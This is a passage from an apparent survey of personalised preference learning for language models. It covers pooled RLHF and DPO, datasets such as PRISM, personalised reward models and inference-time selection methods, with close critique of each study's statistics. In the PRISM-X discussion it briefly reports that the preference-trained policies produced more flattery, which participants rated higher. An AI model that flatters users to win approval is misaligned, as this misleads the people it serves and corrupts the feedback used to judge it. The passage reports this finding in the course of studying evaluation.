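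*The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives experimental support for this. It keeps the pooled data but changes the reward model's loss, because the usual one gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones. With 200,000 training comparisons, this change reduced the angle between the estimated preference vector and the population's true average from about 63° to 41°. Inferring two types of user with expectation-maximization also improved on RLHF, but the results got worse with three or five types, possibly because each type then had too little data. An error of 41° is still large, but the improvement shows that the usual method doesn't extract all the information in the comparisons.

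How often each response appears in comparisons also affects the result, even when nobody's preferences change. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, in which raising the third response's share of comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO prefers. The paper also estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing how often each option was compared could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. Data augmentation changes these frequencies too, so it can change whose preferences the policy follows without adding any information about what people want.

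All the distortion bounds describe the worst possible population, so they don't predict the loss for a typical group of users. They are also close to 1 when choices are very noisy. The potential loss from pooled training is greatest when people choose consistently and differ greatly in how much they care, as when a response slightly pleases most users but is useless to someone who uses a screen reader.

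### What changes when the policy knows the user

These limits apply to a policy that gives everyone the same distribution of answers to a prompt. If the prompt includes the user's preference, the policy can answer A for a user who prefers A and B for a user who prefers B. In the personality test, training on known types raised accuracy for the opposed pair from about 52% to 77%. Real users are harder to describe than simulated ones, so they may benefit less.

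Imperfect information about a user can still help. Suppose the policy is given one earlier choice that points to B, and such choices match the user's taste 73% of the time. The chance that this user wants B rises from 30% to 54%, and the compromise, worth 0.6, is the best answer on average. After two such choices, the chance is 76% and B becomes the best answer. A compromise is therefore useful while the policy has little information about a user, even if it would be a poor permanent answer for everyone.

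Users can state some preferences directly, such as "keep it short", so the model doesn't have to infer them. Many conflicts over length or tone therefore arise only when users don't say what they want. Other preferences are harder to put into words, and some users don't know they could get a different kind of answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also notes that a developer may want one policy for everyone where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

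The policy must also have learned to vary its answers based on information about the user, such as a preference vector or a description added to the prompt. If every training example came from people who wanted long answers, preference training may have taught the policy nothing about writing a good short answer, even if the prompt includes the user's preference for brevity.

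## Tests on people and preferences outside the training data

Most users may want fairly similar things most of the time, so the limits on a single policy don't show how badly existing methods serve real people. Measuring this requires tests on preferences that the training data left out. The table lists four such tests, from the smallest change to the largest.

| Test | What is new at test time | Usual source of the preferences |
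|---|---|---|
| Changed reward mix | Known attributes have different weights | A reward model |
| Unseen attribute | A quality that the training labels ignored now counts | A reward model |
| Unseen group | The labels come from a country or community absent from training | People in that group |
| Unseen real person | The user contributed nothing to the training data | That person |

The robust-training papers go beyond their training data only by testing unseen attributes. The emotion tests and the TPO benchmark change the weights on anger and fear, and the ArmoRM tests score some qualities missing from the training labels. Ramesh and colleagues used real opinions, but all five countries they tested were also in the training data.

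A test on unseen people can still be easy, because someone who shares the annotators' tastes will probably like what the annotators liked. Good results on new people are therefore weak evidence about the coverage gap unless some of them want something unusual. What the model learns about each person beforehand also matters. A pooled policy gets no information about a new user, while a personalised model usually adapts to a few pairs the user has labelled.

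### Datasets that record who chose what

A test on individuals needs data that link each choice to the person who made it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes such data. Its 1,500 participants, English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, completed a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model. They then held 8,011 conversations with various models and scored 68,371 responses. An anonymous identifier links each score to the participant's profile.

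The models in PRISM were instructed to keep every response under 50 words, according to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with some of the same participants. The data therefore cannot show who would want a page about vaccines and who would want three sentences. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so no two judged the same set of responses, and the data do not directly measure how often people disagree.

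*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap with Community Alignment, a dataset whose annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Some prompts went to many annotators. In the table, a comparison means one choice from a set of responses.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
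| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Before collecting these data, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in the five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel advice. In most sets, the responses varied along one of two dimensions from research on values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

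Most people's average choices fell near the middle of both dimensions, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. Countries differed little on these prompts. This is a problem for training that protects the worst-served country, because people who want opposite things would mostly be in the same group.

Some of the spread in scores is due to chance, because each person made only about seven choices on each dimension. If people picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses, their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The survey therefore shows that people differ, but it overstates how much.

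### Choices that can't reveal a preference

People can express a preference only if the responses they choose from differ on it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of users who write that they are struggling with a loss. One wants an answer that draws on their faith, and another wants a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the first user can't express that preference by choosing among them.

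When 21 language models answered the survey prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. On average, four answers sampled independently from one model included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%.

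The researchers then tested what models could learn from each kind of response set. For each PRISM prompt, GPT-4o chose the response that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on these choices with several methods, including DPO. GPT-4o then judged how well the models expressed the value. Models trained on PRISM's original responses beat their starting versions only about half the time, while those trained on the more varied responses won around 70% to 90% of the time.

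Developers can therefore make a missing preference learnable by changing how they generate responses, without a new training algorithm. No reweighting method could have done the same with the original sets, because they lacked the relevant comparisons. But GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment measures whether a model can learn a chosen value, not whether people who hold that value would like the answers.

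### How consistent one person is

Nobody's choices are perfectly predictable, so even a perfect model of a person's tastes would sometimes mispredict what they choose. Kirk and colleagues provide a way to estimate this limit on accuracy. They invited PRISM participants back about two years later, and 530 took part. In each of four sessions on different topics, a participant talked with four models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and separately ranked the four.

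The two judgments came minutes apart and concerned the same conversations, but the highest-rated model was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Kendall's rank correlation between the ratings and the rankings was 0.57. This is the share of pairs placed in the same order minus the share placed in opposite orders, so, ignoring ties, the two judgments agreed on about 78% of pairs.

Suppose that each judgment reflects the person's lasting taste with probability $q$, and that errors in the two judgments are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

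$$q^2+(1-q)^2 = 0.785$$

This gives $q=0.88$, so a model that captured each person's taste perfectly would match about 88% of their recorded choices. The true limit is probably lower, because a passing mood would affect both judgments in the same way and make people look more consistent than they are. The limit would also vary with the task, since people are less consistent when choosing between two nearly identical answers than between a good answer and a bad one.

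Broad preferences seem steadier than individual choices. When participants reread what they had written two years earlier about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their views. Almost half edited the text when invited to, though usually only slightly. A user's description of what they want may therefore stay useful long after it was written, even though their next choice between two answers is uncertain.

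### Learning a user's taste from a few choices

A separate reward model for each person would need far more labels than most people would give. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and co-authors introduced in 2024, uses one reward model for all users. A second network encodes a few of a user's past choices as a vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The reward model can therefore score the same response differently for different users.

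Low-rank reward models, such as LoRe, which Bose and co-authors introduced in 2025, use a simpler structure. Everyone shares a small set of base scores $\phi_1,\ldots,\phi_K$, and user $i$ has a personal weight for each:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

This is the same calculation as with a preference vector, except that training finds the attributes, so nobody has to name them. With two base scores, a new user needs only two weights, which a few of the user's choices can help set. The method also has the same limitation. If no combination of the base scores can express a user's preference, labelling more pairs doesn't help that user.

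Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep this structure but change how the model learns it. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), looks for starting weights that are easy to adapt. Training repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm picks a few users and splits each person's labels, with 10% for adapting and 90% for checking.
2. It starts every user from the same shared weights and adjusts them with one gradient step on the smaller part.
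3. It measures each user's loss on the larger part.
4. It changes the shared starting weights and the base scores to reduce those losses.

As an invented example of the second step, suppose the two base scores measure helpfulness and brevity, and the starting weights are $(1, 0)$. A new user chooses a short answer that scores one point lower than the alternative for helpfulness and three points higher for brevity. The starting weights put the short answer one point behind, so the model gives this choice a probability of only 27%. A single gradient step of size 0.5 on this choice moves the weights to about $(0.63, 1.10)$, which puts the short answer 2.7 points ahead and reverses the prediction. The developer stores only these two weights for the user.

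In practice the step may have a much smaller effect. Its learning rate was 0.001 on the PRISM data, so a user's weights would hardly change unless the base scores were very large. That may be one reason personalisation helped the method so little there.

### Giving more weight to hard-to-learn users

MRM also includes a robust objective, which counts users with high losses more heavily in the fourth step. If $L_i$ is the loss of user $i$ after adapting, training minimises

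$$\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-c}{\gamma}\right)L_i$$

where $c$ is a threshold that separates the harder users from the easier ones, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight rises around it. In the main experiments, each update used two users, half of them counted as hard, and $\gamma$ was 0.5. Suppose their losses are 0.5 and 0.9 and the threshold lies midway, at 0.7. The weights are then 0.40 and 0.60, so the harder user counts one and a half times as much.

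KLDPO applies the same idea to single preference pairs. As with groups, weighting whole people instead of single pairs reduces the effect of one mistaken label. But a person who answers carelessly will also have a high loss, and extra weight on that person won't help the model predict their answers. In tests with eight users per update, concentrating on the hardest tenth gave lower average accuracy than concentrating on the hardest half, and it didn't help the worst-served users either.

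Cai and colleagues tested MRM on two datasets, PRISM and Reddit TLDR. They kept 1,287 people from PRISM, with about six conversations each. Reddit TLDR has 40 annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. In each dataset, half the people were in the training data and half were unseen. The researchers adapted the model to each unseen user with about three conversations in PRISM and 50 labelled pairs in TLDR.

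The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each reward model predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random divisions of the users. The TLDR columns show results after training on 100 pairs per known user. Most methods used embeddings from an existing reward model, and the table includes MRM results with both that model and a newer one.

| Method | PRISM, known | PRISM, unseen | TLDR, known | TLDR, unseen |
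|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.3 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| MRM, same embeddings | 64.8 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.3 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

The personalized models performed about as well for unseen users as for known ones. This is weak evidence that personalization extends to new people, because a single reward model for everyone showed no gap either, and on PRISM neither VPL nor LoRe clearly beat it. The simplest explanation is that the personalized models learned very little about individuals, so having trained on a user's preferences gave them little advantage with that user.

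MRM's advantage is small when it uses the same embeddings as the other methods. It then led the single reward model by 0.7 points for unseen PRISM users and 1.2 for unseen TLDR users. Much of the larger lead that the paper highlights comes from MRM's use of newer embeddings.

An accuracy of 65% is about two-fifths of the way from guessing to the 88% limit estimated above. The comparison is rough because the estimate came from whole conversations, while these models predicted choices between responses. Even so, users' inconsistency probably doesn't explain most of the errors. They are more likely to come from having few choices per person and from how similar PRISM's responses are to each other.

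Two base scores did slightly better than one, and adding more made no clear difference. This fits the idea that a few dimensions describe most people's tastes. But with three conversations per person and responses that all lean the same way, a third dimension could exist and be impossible to detect.

### Are some users really served worse?

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of MRM one at a time and reported results for the users for whom it was least accurate. The first three rows below show their figures for unseen PRISM users, in percentages. The last row is a calculation that assumes the reward model is equally accurate for every user.

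| Version | All unseen users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MRM | 64.9 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| Without the robust objective | 64.5 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 52.7 |
| Without the shared starting weights | 63.1 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 51.4 |
| Everyone at 65%, ten test pairs each | 65.0 | 37.4 | 43.7 | 52.8 |

The robust objective raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average and by 0.7 points for the worst-served tenth of users. Personalisation without it reached 64.5%, 0.3 points above the single reward model. The robust objective therefore supplied slightly more than half of MRM's lead, but neither gain is larger than the variation between random divisions of the users. Learning good starting weights mattered more, since personalisation without them was worse than one model for everyone.

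The last row suggests that chance could also explain the low scores of the worst-served users, which the paper takes as a sign that methods struggle with unusual preferences. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, and half of each person's data was used for testing, so a typical person had about ten test comparisons. Even if the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every person, it would get only three or four out of ten right for some people. Ranking people by these results would put the unlucky ones at the bottom, and the worst tenth would average 37%.

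That is almost exactly what the experiment found, and the figures for the worst fifth and worst half match just as closely. The calculation assumes one test pair per comparison and treats the pairs as independent. Luck would explain less of the spread if each comparison produced several pairs, and more if errors occurred together within a conversation. Either way, the PRISM results are weak evidence that MRM or any other method serves particular people badly.

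A better analysis would divide each person's test pairs in two, use one half to find the worst-served people and measure their accuracy on the other half. Bad luck would not carry over to the second half, so low accuracy there would point to preferences the model serves badly. The TLDR data are better suited to this, since each annotator labelled about 3,750 pairs. MRM also did best for the worst-served TLDR users, but the dataset has so few annotators that the worst-served tenth of the unseen half of them is only two people.

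### A reward model that writes down the user's criteria

The methods above all represent a person by numbers that don't change between requests, but someone may want short answers while driving and longer ones in a relaxed conversation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, Alibaba, 2026) uses a language model as the reward model so that the criteria can change with the request. The model reads three of the user's earlier choices, writes a short description of the person, lists weighted criteria, and scores each response against them.

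In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for music recommendations and the model gives the most weight to specific, useful suggestions. When the same user asks whether people are responsible for immoral actions, the model adds a criterion for considering several philosophical views.

P-GenRM first learned to write such assessments from examples produced by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for scoring the user's chosen response higher and for covering the criteria the user had stated. The last stage of training gradually added harder pairs.

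The developer can also average the model's scores over several runs, some using the person's own earlier choices and others using the choices of people with similar tastes. The table gives percentage accuracy for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| P-GenRM, one assessment | 72.7 | 65.3 |
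| P-GenRM, 32 from the user's choices | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| P-GenRM, 16 from the user's choices and 8 from similar people | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| P-GenRM, 8 from similar people only | 66.9 | 57.7 |

These tests used data from 131 people on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models, and 720 from PRISM. An earlier project had selected this data to be difficult and suitable for personalisation, so the PRISM scores can't be compared directly with those from the MRM experiments. The paper gives one score per dataset, without separating known from unseen users.

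P-GenRM's lead over the single reward model, 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM, combines the effects of personalisation and reasoning before scoring. But the number of examples did matter. On Chatbot Arena, a version trained with one earlier choice per person reached 59.8%, which is worse than ignoring the user. Two choices gave 64.6%, three gave 72.7% and four gave 72.5%. It is odd that the third choice added eight points and the fourth added nothing, and with standard errors of about two points, the exact shape of this curve is uncertain.

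The preferences of similar people can't reliably make up for a new user's lack of examples. When P-GenRM relied only on people with similar tastes (last row of the table), its accuracy on PRISM dropped to 57.7%, below that of the single reward model. Similar people helped more as a supplement. Adding eight of them to 16 assessments based on the user's own choices raised accuracy from 73.9% to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 66.7% to 68.1% on PRISM, although using 32 such assessments instead did almost as well.

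Zhang, Lin and colleagues also checked whether P-GenRM neglected small groups. They sorted the PRISM data into 50 clusters of similar preferences and found accuracies from 58.1% to 75.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Average accuracy was almost the same whether they weighted clusters or comparisons equally, so larger clusters had no general advantage. But the median cluster had only 105 comparisons, and at that size chance alone would vary accuracy by about 4.7 points, so these results, too, can't show which groups the model works badly for.

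The paper's separate test on new users used real people's questions and histories from the StackExchange websites, but those people didn't judge the answers. Six language models wrote the answers, and three language models, two of which had also written answers, scored them. P-GenRM had to rank the six models that wrote the answers. Its average rank correlation with the judges was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a much larger model. That is the smallest possible difference when ranking six items in each of three subjects. Language models also judged the policies trained with P-GenRM, and the paper didn't compare those policies with one trained on pooled labels.

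### Trained policies and real people

Kirk and colleagues come closer to answering the question because people judged the responses of their trained policies. They trained two policies on PRISM, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One used ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled choices, and the other used a personalised form of DPO that adds ten learned vectors to the start of the prompt. Each user's vectors mix the same shared components with different weights. Training also includes a generic user, whose vectors are used for anyone not in the training data.

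The 530 returning participants compared these policies with the original model and with a model that had a written description of the user in its prompt. They didn't know which model was which. The table shows how often each model's opening response was their favourite, and how its average rating (from 0 to 100) after a full conversation differed from the original model's.

| Model | Favourite opening response | Difference in rating |
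|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | n/a |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Personalised DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three-quarters of the improvement came from pooled training. The personalised policy's rating was 1.5 points higher than the pooled policy's, a small but statistically significant difference, but the two did not differ significantly in the rankings. Participants were willing to pay 43 cents a week more for the personalised policy than for the original model, and 33 cents more for the pooled one, although no one actually paid.

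All the participants had supplied training data, so none was a new user. This hardly matters for the pooled policy, because each person contributed less than a thousandth of the data. The pooled policy's advantage would probably extend to new people recruited in the same way. The personalised policy's extra gain would not extend to them, because they would get the generic vectors until the developer trained a set for each of them.

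The study partly tests the effect of adding data from a wider range of people. It suggests that training on contradictory preferences from many countries didn't ruin the result for the average participant. But it included no policy trained on an equal amount of less varied data, so the benefit may come from additional preference training of any kind. PRISM's participants were also mostly White, Western and fluent in English.

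The odds behind the first column imply that, in a direct choice between opening responses, people would pick the pooled policy over the original model about 57% of the time. The averages don't show how many people lost out, because the other 43% of choices could be spread evenly across people or come from a minority who consistently preferred the original.

Longer responses explain part of the preference for the trained policies. Their opening responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the model with a description in its prompt. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled policy's advantage, but the personalised policy kept a significant lead over the original model. Both trained policies also produced more flattery, and people gave flattery higher ratings. A higher rating after a short conversation is therefore an imperfect sign that a policy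 serves someone well.

### Simulated people as a substitute

Many tests of personalisation use language models to simulate people. Kirk and colleagues checked this substitution by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and having it repeat the experiment. Across all participants, the simulated rankings closely matched the real ones, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between the models' overall strengths.

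The match was much weaker for individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations in the person's place. Guessing would give 25%, and participants' own ratings identified their top-ranked model 69% of the time. The order of the models also affected the simulated users' rankings. Those who held their own conversations ranked the first model best in 45% of cases and the last model best in 7%.

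This supports the earlier concern about using simulated personas to fill gaps in training data. Newer and better simulators than GPT-4o exist, but a developer would still need to check them person by person.

### The test that is missing

None of the DRO and augmentation papers described so far trains a policy and then scores it separately for each of a group of real people who contributed no data. MRM uses a robust objective and tests on unseen real people, but it trains only a reward model. In *PRISM-X*, real people judged two trained policies, but they had all contributed data, and neither policy used DRO or synthetic pairs. Mao and colleagues' claim that robust training may still miss part of the range of individual preferences is therefore plausible, but these studies don't test it directly.

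The missing experiment would not be especially expensive. A developer could train three versions of one model, one with DPO, one with KLDPO and one on an augmented dataset, then recruit 200 people who had labelled none of the training pairs. Each person would write prompts and compare the DPO policy's answers with those of one robust policy 100 times. At 50 cents per comparison, testing each robust policy against DPO would cost $10,000. The standard error in one person's result would be about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish a strong, consistent preference from chance.

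The choice of people would matter more than their number. A random sample would consist mostly of users with common tastes, for whom all the policies might do equally well. The developer would need to recruit some people who want things the training data lack, such as answers in a regional idiom or a format that works with a screen reader, and report the results for them separately.

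## Adjusting responses without retraining

Inference-time adjustment leaves a model's weights unchanged and uses extra computation each time a user asks a question. The simplest form is best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates several responses and a scoring rule selects one. Mao and colleagues call retraining costly compared with a method of this kind, Robust Preference Selection (RPS).

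### How RPS chooses a response

RPS needs the user's preference vector, which in the experiments covers two attributes, helpfulness and verbosity. For each question, it takes these steps:

1. The algorithm picks five preference vectors within 30° of the user's.
2. The model writes one response for each vector, with the two weights stated in the system prompt.
3. A reward model scores every response for helpfulness and verbosity.
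4. The algorithm combines those scores using the user's own vector and returns the response with the highest total.

Suppose the user's vector is at 45°, which gives helpfulness and verbosity a weight of 0.71 each. When asked for 45°, the model writes a response that scores 60 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, for a weighted score of 92. When asked for 20°, it writes one that scores 75 and 60, for a weighted score of 95. RPS keeps the second response, even though the model wrote it for a different preference.

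The method relies on the model being better at preferences closer to those in its training. The DPA model was trained on directions from −45° to 0°, so 20° is closer to its training than 45° is. But the algorithm as written takes neighbours on either side of the user's vector. For a user at 45°, none of the permitted range falls within the training directions, and half of it, from 45° to 75°, is even further from them than the user's own vector.

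### The two assumptions

Mao and colleagues prove that RPS should beat sampling five responses for the user's own vector, under two assumptions. The first is that responses written for the neighbouring vectors are better than those written for the user's vector, when each is scored with the vector it was written for. The second, local consistency, is that a small change in direction changes a response's score only slightly. If every response's pair of scores has length at most $R$, a response's scores under two directions separated by an angle $\alpha$ differ by at most $2R\sin(\alpha/2)$.

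These assumptions are too weak to guarantee the result. Suppose the response for 45° scores 70 and 30, worth 70.7 to the user. The response for 20° scores 75 and 20, worth 77.3 to someone at 20° but only 67.2 to the user. Both assumptions hold, but the neighbour's response is worse for the user. With scores from 0 to 100, the bound allows a response's value to differ by as much as 61 points between the two directions. The proof requires the neighbours' responses to be better under the user's own vector, which the paper infers by treating the values under the two directions as approximately equal.

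Mao and colleagues checked that approximation by rotating preference vectors and comparing the scores before and after. The correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 after a rotation of 5° and 0.93 to 0.96 after 10°. They did not test 30°, RPS's limit. They acknowledge that local consistency can fail if the neighbourhood is too wide or a preference has a sharp threshold, as with safety rules. The first assumption fails if the model already handles the user's vector as well as its neighbours. RPS also needs the reward model to score responses reliably for unusual preferences, which the rotation test doesn't check.

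### RPS against best-of-five sampling

The experiments used three 7-billion-parameter models: the DPA model, one trained with DPO, and one with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each answered prompts from UltraFeedback (2,000), HelpSteer (503) and HelpSteer2 (518), for eight directions from 10° to 45°. GPT-4o-mini compared each RPS response with the best of five responses generated for the target vector. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that RPS won at two angles, and the result at 45° when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

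| Model | Prompts | 20° | 45° | 45°, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | UltraFeedback | 53.4 | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| DPA | HelpSteer | 58.0 | 64.3 | 52.2 |
| DPA | HelpSteer2 | 57.8 | 68.8 | 60.9 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 52.3 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| DPO | HelpSteer | 52.6 | 54.5 | 52.4 |
| DPO | HelpSteer2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 51.9 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| SFT | HelpSteer | 55.8 | 59.8 | 54.0 |
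| SFT | HelpSteer2 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 83.5 |

For the DPA model, the advantage grew as the user's vector moved away from the training range, as the theory predicts. The gains were smaller with the second judge, and on HelpSteer the win rate under that judge fell instead, from 58.9% at 20° to 52.2% at 45°. For the DPO model, the win rate on UltraFeedback stayed near 52% at every angle. The standard error for 2,000 prompts is about 1.1 points, so most of these DPO results are only slightly better than chance.

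The SFT model's 94.3% win rate on HelpSteer2 is hard to explain. Mao and colleagues suggest that this model gains the most because it was never trained to follow preference vectors, but at the same angle it won only 52.4% on UltraFeedback. They also give its HelpSteer2 average as 67.3% in the text and 65.4% in the table, while the figures for the eight separate directions average 68.0%.

In a smaller test on HelpSteer2 with a preference vector at 45°, crowdworkers preferred RPS in 72.1% of cases for the DPA model, 50.4% for DPO and 85.5% for SFT. They earned one cent per comparison and judged on behalf of an imaginary user with that vector. Their instructions defined verbosity as an appropriate amount of detail, "not unnecessarily long", whereas a positive weight in the vector favours longer responses. The test therefore gives little information about how people who actually want long answers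 would judge the responses.

RPS may also win simply because five different instructions probably produce more varied responses than one instruction repeated five times, and the best of a more varied set tends to be better even if the average is unchanged. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so increasing the standard deviation from 10 points to 12 raises the expected best score by about 2.3 points. The win rates can't be used to separate this effect from the one in the theory, which is that the neighbours are better trained.

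The results also depend on the settings. On HelpSteer2, changing the limit from 30° to 20° or 40° cut the SFT model's average win rate from 67.3% to about 56%. The DPO model's win rate fell from 53.5% to 48.5% at 20° and 50.1% at 40°. The main experiments used the best of the tested settings for all three models, so a developer using new prompts might see smaller gains.

All of this concerns two attributes. For ten attributes, the paper shows how to build a neighbourhood from only 18 directions, but the construction does not ensure that those directions are better trained than the user's. The tests also did not include any policy trained with DRO or augmented data.

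### REAR: preferences in plain language

RPS can serve only preferences about attributes that its reward model scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, let users state their preferences in words and use the language model's own probabilities to choose among its responses. If $x$ is the question, $p$ the stated preference and $y$ a response, the score is

$$S(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+\lambda\big[\log\pi(y\mid x,p)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

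The bracket measures how much more probable the response becomes when the model is given the preference, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that increase. At $\lambda=1$, the score is the response's ordinary log-probability. The experiments mostly used $\lambda=20$.

Suppose a user wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. A response about study groups has a log-probability of −120 without the preference and −118 with it. A response about a points system has −110 without it and −115 with it. The points system is therefore more probable even when the preference is included. With $\lambda=20$, the study groups score −80 and the points system −210, so REAR picks the study groups.

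The derivation, like DPO's, obtains a reward from the policy's probabilities. It defines the preference part of the reward as the change caused by adding the preference to the prompt, so the reward can always be split this way. Whether that change measures how well a response suits the user must be tested separately.

The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PrefEval, a benchmark of conversations in which a user has revealed a preference. GPT-4.1 judged the responses in every row except the second. The tree search builds a response line by line, using REAR scores to choose which branches to continue.

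| Test | One response | Best of 16, model judges itself | Best of 16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| Implied preference, choice of four answers | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Implied preference, open answer | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Stated preference, then 5 other turns | 13.3 | 16.0 | 29.9 | 33.4 |
| Stated preference, then 100 other turns | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

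REAR helped in every test and worked on a Llama model with the same $\lambda$. With best-of-16 sampling, it beat a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks. But it amplifies the model's own reaction to a preference, so it has less to amplify when that reaction is weak. After 100 other turns, the best score was 7.2. The benchmark uses written preferences and an AI judge, so these figures don't measure how satisfied real users would be.

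The plain-language summary of *REAR* claims that customising a model for every user would require "expensive retraining". That's true if each user gets a separate set of weights, which neither DRO nor data augmentation requires.

### What sampling can't find

Sampling methods can choose only among responses that the base model generates, a limit that *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes as fundamental. In the Community Alignment research, sets of four independent samples included an answer reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time. If every sample were equally likely to reflect those values, the probability for each would be about 4%, and a developer would need 57 samples for a 90% chance of finding one such answer. Adding the preference to the prompt can raise these odds, but only if the model can follow it.

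Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that the model usually does write good personalised responses, but that they are hard to pick out. They sampled up to 64 responses for tasks such as writing a headline in a particular journalist's style. An ideal selector, which had access to the user's actual text, found closer matches as the number of samples grew. The best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of that improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

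The ideal selector's results overstate what is possible, because it picks whichever of 64 samples shares the most wording with one reference text, and some samples will match by luck.

Ma and colleagues also trained a small network with 2.8 million parameters to choose among the samples, using the language model's internal representations of them. The network beat all four reward models on every dataset. But when they gave it another user's profile, the quality of its choices barely changed. The personalisation came from the user's history in the prompt, and the network had mostly learned which responses resemble the kind of text people write for that task. This suggests that better selection may do little for users whose tastes aren't clear from the prompt.

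### Steering each word

Reward-guided decoding doesn't wait for complete responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which scores each possible next token $y_t$ by

$$\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+w\,r(x,y_{\le t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $y_{\le t}$ is the response with the new token added, and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and the second token's reward is one point higher. With $w=1$, the guidance multiplies the second token's probability by 2.7 relative to the first, so the second becomes more likely. The formula is the exact solution of the RLHF objective applied one token at a time, with $w$ in place of $1/\beta$.

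However, a reward model normally learns from complete responses, and here it has to score partial ones. The first five words of an answer about vaccines give it little basis for predicting whether the answer will be short.

Running the reward model at every step is also slow. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports experiments in which ARGS, a standard version of this method, took an average of 14 seconds per prompt. Ma and colleagues avoid most of that delay by using their small network to steer the language model only when the model is uncertain about the next token. On two of their three kinds of task, a single guided response was about as good as the best of two to four samples. On the third, it was no better than the best of two.

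### Ranking well and guiding well

Researchers usually judge a personal reward model by how often it picks the response a user preferred. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether this accuracy predicts how well the model guides decoding. They measured how often the combined score from the language model and the reward model ranked the user's preferred response higher.

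On the TLDR summaries, Kendall's correlation between the two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. At 0.31, the two measures rank a pair of methods in the same order about 65% of the time, and at 0.08, about 54%. Only eight methods had both measurements, and if each counted as one data point, chance would typically move the correlation by about 0.29 either way. The true relationship could therefore be considerably stronger or absent.

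Comparing the guided models' outputs with what users had written gives more direct evidence. Rezk and colleagues used researchers' abstracts as prompts and measured word overlap between the generated titles and the real ones with a score called ROUGE-1. The table gives results for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward model's ranking accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
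| No guidance | n/a | 45.5 |
| One reward model for everyone | 85.0 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 46.0 |
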